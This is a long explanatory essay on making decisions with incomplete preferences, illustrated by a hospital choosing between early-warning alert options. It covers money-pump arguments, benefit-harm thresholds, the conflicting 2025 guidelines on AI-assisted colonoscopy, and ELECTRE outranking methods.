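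Dropping the axiom doesn't mean giving up mathematics. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to the standard theory for people who can't compare every pair of options. In a correction with the same main title, Aumann (1964) repaired two of the theorems by adding further assumptions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that under the remaining standard axioms and a technical condition on the outcomes, a set of utility functions $U$ can represent such preferences in place of a single function:

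$$X \succsim Y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(X) \ge u(Y)\ \text{for every } u \text{ in } U$$

Here $X \succsim Y$ means that $X$ is at least as good as $Y$. The hospital's table of rates works like this. Each rate $\lambda$ gives one function, $u_\lambda = E - C/\lambda$, where $E$ is the number of patients recognised early and $C$ is the number of false alarms. One option ranks above another only if it scores higher at every rate in the range. As the rate rises, the difference between two options' scores always moves in the same direction, so the hospital needs to check only the lowest and highest rates. With a range of 5 to 100, it can't rank any of the three options above another.

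The way an organisation asks about preferences can hide these gaps. If a questionnaire makes nurses choose between A and B, even answers picked at random look like preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the data developers use to align AI systems with human values, since people comparing two answers usually can't reply that neither is better. The hospital should offer "I can't rank these" as a separate answer from "equally good", and could repeat some questions with a small improvement to one option.

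### The case for using a score anyway

The hospital has to choose, and defenders of a single score argue that any choice implies a rate of exchange between burden and benefit, even if the committee calls the two incommensurable. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that people have often defended completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, by saying that "people, in the end, make choices".

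Implicit exchange rates between burden and benefit can also be inconsistent. Suppose one ward accepts 600 extra false alarms to find ten more patients, while another refuses 200 to find ten more. If the hospital reversed both decisions, it would find the same number of patients with 400 fewer false alarms. Applying one stated rate to both wards would have prevented this waste.

This is a good reason to use one working rate for many similar, small decisions, but it doesn't show that a true rate exists. A choice usually reveals much less than an exact rate. For example, choosing B over A and C is consistent with every rate from 10 to 63. Having to choose also doesn't show that the options are equally good. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. The person might pick one arbitrarily, but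 adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't settle the choice, whereas it would if the two were equally good.

A more technical argument is that gaps in a ranking can cost money. Suppose the hospital runs Option A and can't rank it against Option B. In January it switches to B, which is permissible because B is not worse. In June it pays the supplier £5,000 to restore the old settings and switches back to A, which is also permissible if the fee is too small to make A worse than B. The hospital now has the system it started with and £5,000 less.

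Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that this simple version has a weakness, because the hospital could just as permissibly have stayed with B. Gustafsson therefore constructs a sequence in which the person is required to pay. In the hospital's case, a supplier would announce these offers in advance, with fees too small to help the hospital rank A against B:

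1. Keep A for a £1,000 fee, or go on to step 2.
2. Keep A for a £2,000 fee, or go on to step 3.
3. Switch to B for free, or go on to step 4.
4. Keep A for free, or switch to B for a £1,000 fee.

The hospital could keep A for free by going on to the end. But suppose it reasons backwards and follows a cautious rule of never going on if that could turn out worse than stopping and couldn't turn out better. At step 4 it might choose either offer. Going on from step 3 therefore risks B with a fee, which is worse than B for free, and A would be no better than B, so the hospital would stop at step 3 and take B. The choice at step 2 is then really between A with a £2,000 fee and B, and it might choose either. Going on from step 1 therefore risks the £2,000 fee and couldn't lead to anything better than A for £1,000, so the hospital stops at step 1 and pays £1,000 to keep A.

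### Choice rules that remember earlier choices

Thornley replies that people with gaps in their rankings can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. In the January example, the hospital gave up A without a fee, so in June it stays with B rather than take A with a fee. In the supplier's sequence, the hospital has turned down B for free by step 4, so it keeps A for free rather than pay for B. It can foresee this at step 1, so it has no reason to pay there.

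The policy never makes the hospital choose an option it considers worse than another still available. Thornley proves this for people who have transitive preferences, know all the offers in advance and can reason backwards from them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extends the result to decisions under uncertainty. Petersen adapts a rule that Bradley proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). At each point, the person considers the plans that are acceptable at that time and excludes any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point.

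Gustafsson objects to letting earlier choices matter at all. On this view, the hospital's inability by June to have A without the fee is a sunk cost, and only the options still open should guide the choice. The objection is serious, but the reason for ignoring sunk costs is that they can lead people to choose a worse future. Thornley's policy only excludes some of the options that the hospital's preferences would otherwise permit, so the hospital gives up nothing by following it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists don't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. They require only that a person's preferences could be extended to a coherent complete ranking. The hospital's preferences meet this requirement because any single rate from its range would produce such a ranking.

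Money pumps therefore don't oblige the hospital to invent an exact rate, but they are a good reason to keep records. If A and B remain incomparable after everyone has seen the evidence, the hospital can choose either, explain which considerations it acted on, and record what it rejected and on what terms. Unlike a rule of staying with the status quo, this doesn't favour the system already running. If the hospital chooses B and somebody later proposes going back to A, it should check that the new terms are no worse than those it once refused. It can still change its mind, since Broome sees nothing irrational in reversing a choice, provided that the person gives up the earlier judgement instead of endorsing both. A year of data showing that Option B misses more patients than expected would justify a reversal, but a new manager's preference for the old settings would not.

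## How much benefit justifies a burden

If a committee can't agree on an exchange rate, it can more easily ask its members for a benefit threshold, the smallest benefit that justifies a stated burden. The committee first tells them the extra burden of Option A over Option C, which is 2,400 more false alarms, 413 more hours of work and a workload score 14 points higher. It then asks how many more patients staff would have to recognise early to justify all of this. Option A finds 80 more patients than Option C, so it meets a threshold of 60 but not one of 100.

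The committee needs a single measure of the benefit, but it can list the burdens separately. It doesn't have to decide how many of the 60 patients make up for the hours and how many make up for the strain.

A threshold also does not have to grow in proportion to the burden. With a fixed exchange rate of $\lambda$ false alarms per patient, the benefit needed to justify $C$ false alarms is $C/\lambda$, so doubling the alarms doubles the number of patients required. But a nurse might accept the 500 extra false alarms of Option B if it found 10 more patients, which is 50 alarms per patient. The same nurse might want 70 more patients for the further 1,900 alarms of Option A, or about 27 alarms per patient, because those alarms would fall on shifts that are already hard. By these thresholds, Option B is worth its extra alarms because it finds 50 more patients than Option C, but Option A is not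 worth the further alarms because it finds only 30 more than Option B.

The drawback is that each answer applies only to the burden described. If the supplier halves the number of false alarms, the hospital has to ask again.

### The benefit-harm trade-off method

Medical researchers have a standard way of finding such thresholds, called the benefit-harm trade-off method. Hansford, Buchbinder and colleagues (2025), in *The smallest worthwhile effect on pain and function for rotator cuff repair*, used it with people who had long-term shoulder pain. They wanted to know how much better an operation to repair the shoulder's tendons would have to be than two alternatives: a smaller operation without the repair, and treatment without surgery. For each alternative, the survey went as follows:

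1. Describe both treatments, including their costs, risks and inconvenience. The researchers told participants that the alternative would improve their symptoms by 20% within six months.
2. Ask whether the person would have the repair if it brought total recovery. Anyone who says no skips the remaining questions.
3. Ask how much improvement, on top of the 20%, would make the repair worthwhile.
4. Lower that figure by 10 percentage points at a time until the person says no. The last figure accepted is that person's threshold.
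5. Take the median of everyone's thresholds.

Fifty-six people took part, and their median threshold was an extra 40% improvement in pain and function over either alternative. Thresholds varied widely. When the alternative was the smaller operation, the middle half ranged from 20% to about 60%.

These medians leave out the people who said no at step 2. In the comparison with the smaller operation, 17 of 53 people would not have had the repair even for a total recovery. Hansford and colleagues excluded them as unrepresentative of patients considering surgery. That makes sense for an operation, which people can decline. But a nurse can't opt out of a ward's alert system, so a hospital that surveys its nurses should include the ones who answer "never". Counting the 17 as having higher thresholds than the other 36 raises the median from 40% to about 60%, because the median of all 53 is the 27th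 lowest threshold, which lies near the top of the middle half of the 36.

The median also depends on who answers. Women wanted about 22 percentage points more improvement than men before they would choose the repair over the smaller operation (95% confidence interval 9 to 36), and 70% of the participants were women. Hansford and colleagues tried to check whether people gave the same answers a week later, but only 25 responded. Agreement was moderate (0.76 for one comparison and 0.60 for the other, where 1 is perfect), but the sample was too small to measure it well.

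For *Public acceptance and expectations for Lecanemab*, Tajika, Omae and colleagues (2026) surveyed 658 people in Japan about a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. They told respondents that 50 in 100 patients keep their cognitive function for a year without the drug, then asked how many would have to keep it with the drug to justify the side effects, the cost and an infusion every two weeks. The median answer was 15 more in 100, while the researchers put the drug's actual effect at about 8 more. Some people's answers to such questions do not reflect a trade-off at all.

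About a third of people in the first round said they would accept the drug for a family member even if it had no effect. Four months later, Tajika and colleagues resurveyed the 250 people who had given a threshold of zero for a relative or for someone else. Of the 204 who replied, only 111 still gave zero. Most of those who explained their answers wrote of hope, and others feared dementia or wanted to avoid regret. These reasons are understandable, but they don't indicate how much benefit would justify the infusions.

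Tajika and colleagues concluded that nearly half the respondents (254 of 533) found the drug's present effect worthwhile for a relative. They counted a threshold of 10 as met by an effect of 8, because the answers came in steps of five. They also left out 125 people who would have refused the drug for a relative even if it worked for everyone. Including them lowers the share to 39%.

A hospital can guard against some of these problems by asking people with a threshold of zero for their reasons and by repeating the questions a few weeks later. It can also start half the participants from a large benefit and half from a small one, since the starting figure may influence where people stop.

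### Worthwhile and noticeable benefits

People sometimes confuse a worthwhile benefit with a noticeable one. Researchers who measure symptoms often use the minimum clinically important difference, roughly the smallest change that matters to a patient. For a common shoulder questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, estimates of this difference run from 13.5 to 28 points. The 40% improvement that Hansford and colleagues' participants wanted works out to 28 points, the top of that range.

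Researchers usually treat the minimum important difference as a property of the questionnaire, whichever treatment people receive. A worthwhile benefit depends on the treatment's burden, so the two standards can differ. In earlier surveys about low back pain, people wanted a 20% improvement from exercise and 30% from anti-inflammatory drugs, both less than the 40% that people with shoulder pain wanted from surgery.

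The ten-point standard for the workload questionnaire works like a minimum important difference. It suggests that nurses would notice the move from Option A to Option B, but the hospital can't use it to decide whether the lighter workload is worth recognising 30 fewer patients early.

A benefit can also be worthwhile even if nobody notices it. If a doctor removes a growth that would have become cancer, the patient will not feel any different.

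### GRADE decision thresholds

Panels that write medical guidelines have to judge the size of many such effects. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating evidence and turning it into recommendations. Members typically label each benefit and harm as trivial, small, moderate or large, but they had no general figures for where one label ends and the next begins.

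Morgano, Wiercioch and colleagues (2025), in *Defining decision thresholds for judgments on health benefits and harms*, derived such figures from a survey. They randomly assigned medical scenarios to 409 clinicians, researchers, patient representatives, members of the public and others, and 288 of them rated at least one scenario. Participants gave the range of differences in risk that they would call small and the range they would call moderate, which together locate all three boundaries between the four labels. Their judgements seemed to depend on the size of the effect and the importance of the outcome together, so a small reduction in deaths could count for as much as a large reduction in a mild illness.

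The official *GRADE Guidance* (2025) on these thresholds describes two main approaches, which panels can combine. A panel can survey its own decision makers about each outcome, or it can calculate the thresholds from general coefficients and the value people place on the outcome. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$T = \frac{k}{v}$$

where $T$ is the difference in risk at which one label gives way to the next, $k$ is the coefficient for that boundary, and $v$ is how bad the outcome is, from 0 for no loss to 1 for death. With an invented coefficient of 0.002 for the boundary between trivial and small, a treatment would have to prevent 20 deaths per 10,000 people for the effect to count as small. For an outcome a tenth as bad, it would have to prevent 200 cases.

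These thresholds make it harder for a panel to call the same effect trivial in a treatment it dislikes and small in one it likes. But they classify each effect separately, so a panel that has labelled both the benefit and the burden small still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the burden. The calculated version also covers only health outcomes, so a hospital would have to survey its own people to decide how many extra staff hours count as a small burden.

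### Whose threshold, and when to set it

In the shoulder survey, the person who would have the operation would also get the relief, so their own threshold is the right one for their decision. On a ward, nurses do the extra work and patients get the benefit. Neither a nurse who demands 300 more early recognitions nor a patient's relative who demands only one loses much by doing so. An average of their answers would mostly depend on how many of each the hospital asked.

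The hospital can ask patients how many more early recognitions would justify the extra night-time examinations, and ask nurses how many would justify their extra workload. If Option A meets the patients' threshold but not the nurses', the hospital knows it has to negotiate with the nurses. It can then ask them for a new threshold that assumes an extra colleague on each night shift. People who chose or sold the system should not set the threshold, because they have a stake in a low one.

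As with exchange rates, the hospital should set the threshold before anyone sees the results. If committee members already know that Option A finds 80 more patients, someone who likes the system can sincerely settle on a threshold of 70, and someone who dislikes it on 90. Nobody, including those two members, can then tell whether each figure came from thinking about the burden or from knowing the result. Hansford and colleagues are using their threshold to decide how many patients to enrol in a trial of the shoulder repair, so they must set it before the trial has a result.

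This is harder for a system already in use, because the hospital has seen some of its results. The hospital can put the questions to nurses and patients who have not seen those results, or set a threshold now and apply it to next year's results.

### AI in colonoscopy: a small benefit and a common burden

In 2025, three expert panels reached three different conclusions about computer-aided detection in colonoscopy, software that marks possible growths. They relied on largely the same evidence, so their disagreement shows that panels can reach different conclusions when nobody has set a benefit threshold.

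The evidence on detection came from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with the software and 36.7% without it. They also found polyps that could not turn into cancer in more colonoscopies (34.0% against 28.8%). None of the trials measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer or died of it.

To fill that gap, Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, simulated ten years in the lives of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69. The European panel's statement, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, gives these results per 10,000 people:

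| Over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Bleeding | 19 | 20 | 1 more (9 fewer to 11 more) |

About 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer avoided (635 ÷ 11), and about 318 for each death avoided. For a single patient, the software raises the chance of needing another colonoscopy by about 1 in 16 and lowers the chance of cancer by about 1 in 900.

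The burden is much more certain than the benefit. If the software prevented 35 cancers, the top of the range, the ratio would fall to about 18 people per cancer prevented. At the bottom of the range, there would be more cancers with the software than without it.

The estimate of 11 cancers also depends on an assumption that the interval may not account for. In earlier observational studies, patients of doctors who found more adenomas had fewer cancers later, and the researchers applied that relationship to the adenomas found with software. Clinical experts who advised NICE on *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) doubted that this was justified. They said the relationship predates AI and probably reflects good technique, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. Software can only mark what the camera shows. One expert added that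 fewer than 1 in 1,000 polyps under 5 mm turn into cancer, and most of the extra polyps found with software seem to be small.

The balance also depends on who has the colonoscopy. For people who have one after a positive stool test, Hassan and colleagues estimated 5 fewer cancers and only 82 more people in follow-up per 10,000, or about 16 more people in follow-up for each cancer avoided. The extra burden is smaller because more than half of this group need follow-up with or without the software. But the benefit is smaller too, and the interval around the estimate again includes an increase in cancers.

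### Why the three panels disagreed

The panel assembled by the medical journal *BMJ* and the MAGIC Evidence Ecosystem Foundation advised weakly against routine use, citing benefits that were small and uncertain, and burdens that many patients would probably bear (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way (Sultan and colleagues, *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised weakly in favour, by 13 votes to 6.

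The panels had members in common. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the American panel, is an author of both the BMJ guideline and the simulation, so it would be hard to argue that one panel had missed something the others knew.

Differences in scope explain part of the split. The BMJ panel covered anyone having a colonoscopy, including people with symptoms such as bleeding, and took the point of view of an individual patient. It left costs and fairness for a later update, whereas the American panel considered costs and resources. The European panel limited its advice to screening and to surveillance of people who have had polyps.

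But scope can't explain the direction of the disagreement. Adding the software's cost should have made the American panel more negative than the BMJ panel, but it was less negative. The 19 Europeans who voted disagreed with each other even though they all had the same scope and the same tables.

The panels also responded differently to the uncertainty. Sultan and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on the critical outcomes as very low and gave this as one reason for making no recommendation. The other two panels also considered the evidence weak, but they made recommendations, which they labelled weak. Under GRADE, a weak recommendation means that patients and doctors may reasonably choose either way, so the advice for and the advice against differ less than they seem to.

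Differences in values account for most of the remaining disagreement. The European vote is an unusually clear example. Members chose between two prepared statements that drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer and death, the other to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety, and the diagnosis of growths that would never have caused harm. The society had barred members with financial interests in the software from voting. If four of the 13 members in favour had voted the other way, the recommendation would have gone against the software by 10 to 9.

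Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, who did not help write its guideline, reached the same conclusion. He told GI & Hepatology News that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical," and added that other organizations could reasonably recommend for or against the software. The Hospitalist (2025) also carried his comments.

Both European statements nevertheless make a factual claim about what "most well-informed patients" would want, and the claims contradict each other. Neither claim had direct evidence. According to Bretthauer and colleagues, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about this software, so it inferred what most patients would want, and the European panel did the same. The BMJ panel knew from more general research that patients value a lower risk of death and worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and more frequent colonoscopies,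 but that research could not show how much benefit patients would require.

The benefit-harm trade-off method could supply the missing figure. Researchers would tell people who are due for a colonoscopy that the software will send 635 more people in 10,000 for follow-up, and ask how many cancers it would have to prevent to be worthwhile. If the estimate of 11 prevented cancers is right, a median answer of 5 would support the European advice, and a median of 30 would support the BMJ panel's. The survey would replace the panels' guesses about patients with patients' own answers and show how widely those answers vary, but it would not make the estimate of 11 any more certain. If the answers vary as much as in the shoulder survey, letting each patient choose would be better than any rule for everyone.

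### What the software costs

Health Technology Wales, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-assisted endoscopy in the detection of gastrointestinal cancer* (2024), reached a more favourable conclusion than any of the three panels. It supported routine adoption of the software, which it estimated would cost £4,197 per QALY gained, well below the usual British thresholds. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the software was cost-effective in 89% of simulations.

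In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted lower gastrointestinal (GI) endoscopy* (2025), the Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG) reports an extra cost of £2.84 per patient and a gain of 0.0007 QALYs, about six hours in full health. Because both figures are so small, slight changes in the assumptions can greatly change the cost per QALY. It rose above £20,000 in three scenarios: when all the extra adenomas were low-risk, when the analysts counted the worsening of missed adenomas only up to the next screening invitation, and when they included the full cost of removing every harmless polyp.

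The scenario with only low-risk adenomas, in which the software looks like poor value, deserves the most attention because it may be closer to the trial results than the main analysis is. In the main analysis, the Welsh analysts assumed that 9% of the extra adenomas would be high-risk, the same share as among adenomas generally. But their own review of the trials found no evidence that the software improved detection of advanced adenomas.

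A clinic deciding whether to keep software it already has weighs different costs from one deciding whether to buy it. The Welsh figure includes £12.49 per patient for the system, based on a price of £42,554 spread over four years and 71 colonoscopies a month. In the model, the software saved money if it cost less than £9.35 per patient, and it stayed below £20,000 per QALY up to about £23 per patient. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026) lists current prices. A clinic that has bought ENDO-AID, one of the systems, can't recover the purchase price, but after the first year it pays only £3,189 a year for maintenance, or about £3.74 per patient at the same rate of use. A clinic that rents GI Genius, another system, for £1,500 a month pays about £21 per patient before tax and could save all of it by stopping. On cost alone, the clinic that bought its system has a much stronger case for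 continuing, although the software may do no more for its patients.

### Trials and guidance since 2025

Newer trials have made the benefit look smaller for people with a positive stool test. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses an Italian trial that randomised more than 1,000 such people. Doctors using the software found more adenomas overall but no more advanced ones, the kind most closely linked to later cancer. The earlier, larger CADILLAC trial in the same population had a similar result. Puig and Pellisé suggest that the software adds little because doctors in these programmes already find most of the important growths. The Italian trial was also mildly reassuring about burden, because doctors using the software did not remove more harmless polyps.

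In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 studies of eight systems, with searches up to June 2025, and found no data on later cancers or deaths. A large study called ACCEPT is under way, and Puig and Pellisé expect such studies to be essential for finding out whether better detection prevents cancer.

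In March 2026, NICE allowed the NHS to use six systems for four years while their makers collect evidence, a position none of the three panels had taken. The systems may not be used in people with diagnosed inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer. NICE will check each year that the companies are collecting the evidence, and may revise or withdraw its guidance if they are not. It also advises hospitals to consider the four-year limit when negotiating the length of contracts.

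NICE's economic results were less reassuring than the Welsh ones. Every software system in the model came out as cost-effective, but each had only about a 50% probability of being so. The model also left out the cost of placing more people under surveillance, the main burden in the simulation by Hassan and colleagues. Some committee members noted that even minor changes to the assumptions could reverse the conclusion.

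The recommendations require the companies to measure adenoma detection by type and size, cancers found after colonoscopy, and changes in how doctors manage patients. They do not specify how large a reduction in cancers would justify the extra follow-up. Unless someone sets that figure before the results arrive, the reviewers in 2030 could have better data and still split in the same way as the 2025 panels.

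Clinics that already use the software can reduce the burden without waiting for those results. Most of the burden comes from the rules about who needs another colonoscopy, which doctors wrote before software began finding so many small polyps. The AGA says that guidance on follow-up intervals should be reassessed for this reason. If a new rule spared 400 of the 635 extra people from follow-up without missing any cancers, the burden would fall from 58 to about 21 people per cancer avoided. Some patients who would refuse the software under the current rules might then accept it.

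## Comparing options on several criteria without adding them up

A benefit threshold needs a single measure of benefit. The hospital has two, the number of patients recognised early and the size of the detection gap, and its committee may not want to say how many more patients recognised early would make up for a one-point wider gap. The committee can instead compare the options on one criterion at a time, without adding up the results. This comparison again includes all three options and leaves out the ceilings.

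### Removing dominated options

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose somebody proposes Option D, which is Option B plus a central desk that reviews every alert before passing it on. Option D finds 345 patients, takes 300 hours, scores 53 for workload and has a gap of 5 points. Option B finds more patients with fewer hours and a lighter workload, and its gap is the same. The committee can drop D without agreeing on any weights, because B is better for anyone who cares about all four criteria, however they weight them.

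None of the original three options dominates another, since A is best on patients and gap, C is best on hours and workload, and B lies between them on all four criteria. This is typical of the options left after removing dominated ones, where doing better on one criterion means doing worse on another.

Dominance depends on the list of criteria. If the list included how quickly someone responds to an alert, and the central desk were quicker, D would no longer be dominated. A longer list makes dominance rarer, so the committee should settle the list before it looks at the options. It should also record the options it drops, because D may be second best, in which case the hospital would want it back if the supplier withdrew the higher cutoff.

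### Outranking

To get further, the committee needs to say something about how much each criterion matters, but it doesn't need exchange rates. One way is outranking, which the French researcher Bernard Roy introduced in the 1960s with a family of methods called ELECTRE. An option outranks another if enough criteria support the claim that it is at least as good, and no criterion counts too strongly against that claim. Suppose the committee agrees on these settings:

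| Criterion | Weight | Indifference threshold | Veto threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients recognised early | 0.4 | 10 patients | 50 patients |
| Staff hours | 0.2 | 100 hours | None |
| Workload score | 0.2 | 5 points | 10 points |
| Detection gap | 0.2 | 2 points | None |

False alarms are not on the list because they largely determine the hours, and listing both would count much of the same burden twice.

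The weights work like votes. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, point out that this voting power doesn't depend on the unit or range of the scale, so recording hours as minutes would change nothing. An option gets a criterion's full weight if it is better, equal, or worse by no more than the indifference threshold. Its support is the sum of those weights. If higher numbers are better (for burdens, reverse the sign), the support for $x$ over $y$ is

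$$c(x,y) = \sum_{j\,:\; x_j \,\ge\, y_j - q_j} w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $q_j$ its indifference threshold. Then $x$ outranks $y$ if the support reaches a required level, here 0.6, and $x$ is not worse than $y$ by more than the veto threshold on any criterion. This is the simple, all-or-nothing version that Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, trace to the first ELECTRE method.

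| Claim | Criteria in support | Support | Veto | Outranks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | All four | 1.0 | None | Yes |
| C over B | Hours, workload | 0.4 | None | No |
| B over A | Hours, workload, gap | 0.6 | None | Yes |
| A over B | Patients, gap | 0.6 | Workload, 11 points worse | No |
| A over C | Patients, gap | 0.6 | Workload, 14 points worse | No |
| C over A | Hours, workload | 0.4 | Patients, 80 fewer | No |

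Option B outranks both A and C. C takes 91 fewer hours than B and scores 3 points lower for workload, but both differences are within the indifference thresholds, so B has full support against C. B's support against A only just reaches the required level.

Options A and C are incomparable because neither outranks the other. A tie would require each to outrank the other. The committee can choose B without ranking A against C.

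With these weights, support can only be a multiple of 0.2, so requiring 0.7 has the same effect as requiring 0.8. At that level B still outranks C but no longer outranks A. The committee could drop C but would have to choose between A and B in some other way.

### What the thresholds mean

Indifference thresholds should reflect how imprecise the data are. Roy, Figueira and Almeida-Dias (2012), in *Discriminating thresholds as a tool to cope with imperfect knowledge*, give the example of projects whose duration nobody can estimate to within a month. A one-month difference is then too small to show which project is quicker, while a difference of more than two months is enough. At exactly two months, an analyst would hesitate. More elaborate versions such as ELECTRE III account for this hesitation by using two thresholds and giving an option part of the weight when the difference falls between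 them.

Thresholds can also grow with the quantity being compared. In another of Roy and colleagues' examples, a renovation forecast to cost €16 million is not significantly more expensive than one forecast at €15 million, but one above €17 million is. When the baseline is a €40 million project, one at €42 million is not significantly more expensive, but one above €45 million is.

By this standard, the hospital's threshold of 10 patients looks too low. If patients deteriorate independently, chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 350 by nearly 20. With a threshold of 30, Option B would count as no worse than A at finding patients, and its support against A would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. A committee might still keep the lower threshold if it had several years of data.

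The veto threshold, by contrast, marks a deficit so large that no amount of support should outweigh it. The hospital's ten-point workload veto is hard to justify on that basis, because Gong and colleagues treat ten points as the smallest difference that matters. The committee would need a further reason, for instance that a ten-point difference in the average hides a much larger one on the worst shifts.

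Without this veto, A and B would outrank each other and so be tied, and A would outrank C. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review of ways to combine indicators, classes ELECTRE methods without a veto as partially compensatory. In these methods, an option can outrank another however bad its result on one criterion, if enough other criteria favour it.

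### When a weighted sum is better

The usual alternative is a weighted sum. An analyst rescales each criterion so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds the results. With the same weights, Option B scores 0.72, A 0.60 and C 0.40.

The weights mean something different in the sum, where 0.4 is the value of going from 300 patients to 380 and 0.2 is the value of going from 580 hours to 167. One patient is therefore worth about 10 hours, an exchange rate that nobody on the committee chose. This is why Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, considers it unreliable to ask people how important each criterion is. They would give the same number for both methods, but it would mean votes in one and an exchange rate in the other.

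A sum can also hide a large weakness. Figueira and colleagues compare two options scored out of 10 on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 against 8.1, despite being 3.1 points behind on the last criterion. Raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the ranking. With an indifference threshold of 1 point, that change doesn't affect either option's support. With a veto threshold of 3 points, the 3.1-point gap prevents the first option from outranking the second.

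But outranking discards information that a sum would use. Once a difference exceeds the indifference threshold, its size no longer matters unless it triggers a veto. Option B takes 322 fewer hours than A, but its support would be the same if it took 101 fewer hours or the same number as A. If the committee can measure every criterion and defend rates for trading one against another, it should use those rates.

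Figueira and colleagues also concede that ELECTRE methods are unsuitable when every option needs a score, as when a health authority divides a budget among forty systems according to merit. They add that the methods' way of combining criteria works best with more than five criteria, up to twelve or thirteen. The hospital has four, which is why a single vote can decide whether B outranks A. For a committee in this position, outranking is more useful as a check on the weighted sum than as a replacement. Here both methods favour B, though neither puts it far ahead of A under every reasonable setting.

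### Cycles

Outranking can also go round in a circle. Suppose a hospital compares three other options on three criteria with equal weights, the same indifference thresholds and no vetoes:

| | Patients recognised early | Workload score | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 380 | 60 | 6 |
| Y | 350 | 40 | 9 |
| Z | 320 | 50 | 3 |

X outranks Y on patients and gap, Y outranks Z on patients and workload, and Z outranks X on workload and gap. Two of the three criteria (0.67) support each ranking, so whichever option the hospital picks, another outranks it.

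This is the Condorcet paradox, known from elections, with criteria in place of voters. If each of three criteria ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or about 1 in 18. Cycles are more likely in larger problems, and Figueira and colleagues cite a calculation that puts the chance at 50% with 25 voters and 11 candidates. Real criteria don't rank options at random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

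Defenders of outranking reply that a comparison on several criteria doesn't have to produce a neat order. Two of the three criteria do favour each option over the next, and a method that always produces a ranking has to bring in something else, such as exchange rates, to settle the order. That is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help a committee that has to choose soon. Raising the required level to 0.7 would remove the cycle, but then none of the three would outrank another. The committee would do better to treat X, Y and Z as unranked and look for a fourth option, or ask whether one criterion deserves more weight than the others.

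### Results that change when an option is added

To turn pairwise results into a ranking, an analyst can use the Copeland score from social choice theory, which is the number of options each one outranks minus the number that outrank it. In the hospital's case, B scores 2, while A and C each score −1. Suppose the analyst adds an older scoring chart for nurses to the comparison. The chart finds 285 patients, takes 170 hours, scores 50 for workload and has a gap of 12 points. B and C both outrank it, but A doesn't, because A's workload is 12 points heavier. C's score rises to 0 and A's stays at −1, so C now ranks ahead of A although neither has changed.

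Option C dominates the chart, so a committee that removed dominated options first would have avoided this reversal. A new option that nothing dominates could still cause a reversal. Figueira and colleagues answer that when a new option reverses the order of two others, the comparison between those two was not robust. That is true here, since A and C were incomparable and only the counting ranked them. The reversal did not change the choice of B.

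Weighted sums have the same problem if the analyst rescales the criteria to fit the options. Suppose the hospital also considers extra rounds by nurses, which would take 3,000 hours and fall within the existing range on every other criterion. The 0.2 weight on hours previously covered a range of 413 hours and now covers 2,833, so each hour counts for about a seventh as much. Option A's score rises to 0.77 and B's to 0.76, which puts A ahead. An analyst can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before anyone proposes options.

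### Settings chosen to fit

A more practical objection is that outranking has many settings, so people who already favor an option can look for settings that make it win. The next table shows which option wins each comparison when the committee changes one setting at a time.

| Change | B or C? | A or B? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | Incomparable |
| Required support of 0.7 | B | Incomparable | Incomparable |
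| Weight of 0.45 for patients, the rest shared equally | B | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| No indifference threshold for the gap | B | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| Indifference threshold of 30 patients | B | B | Incomparable |
| Workload veto at 14 points | B | Tied | A |

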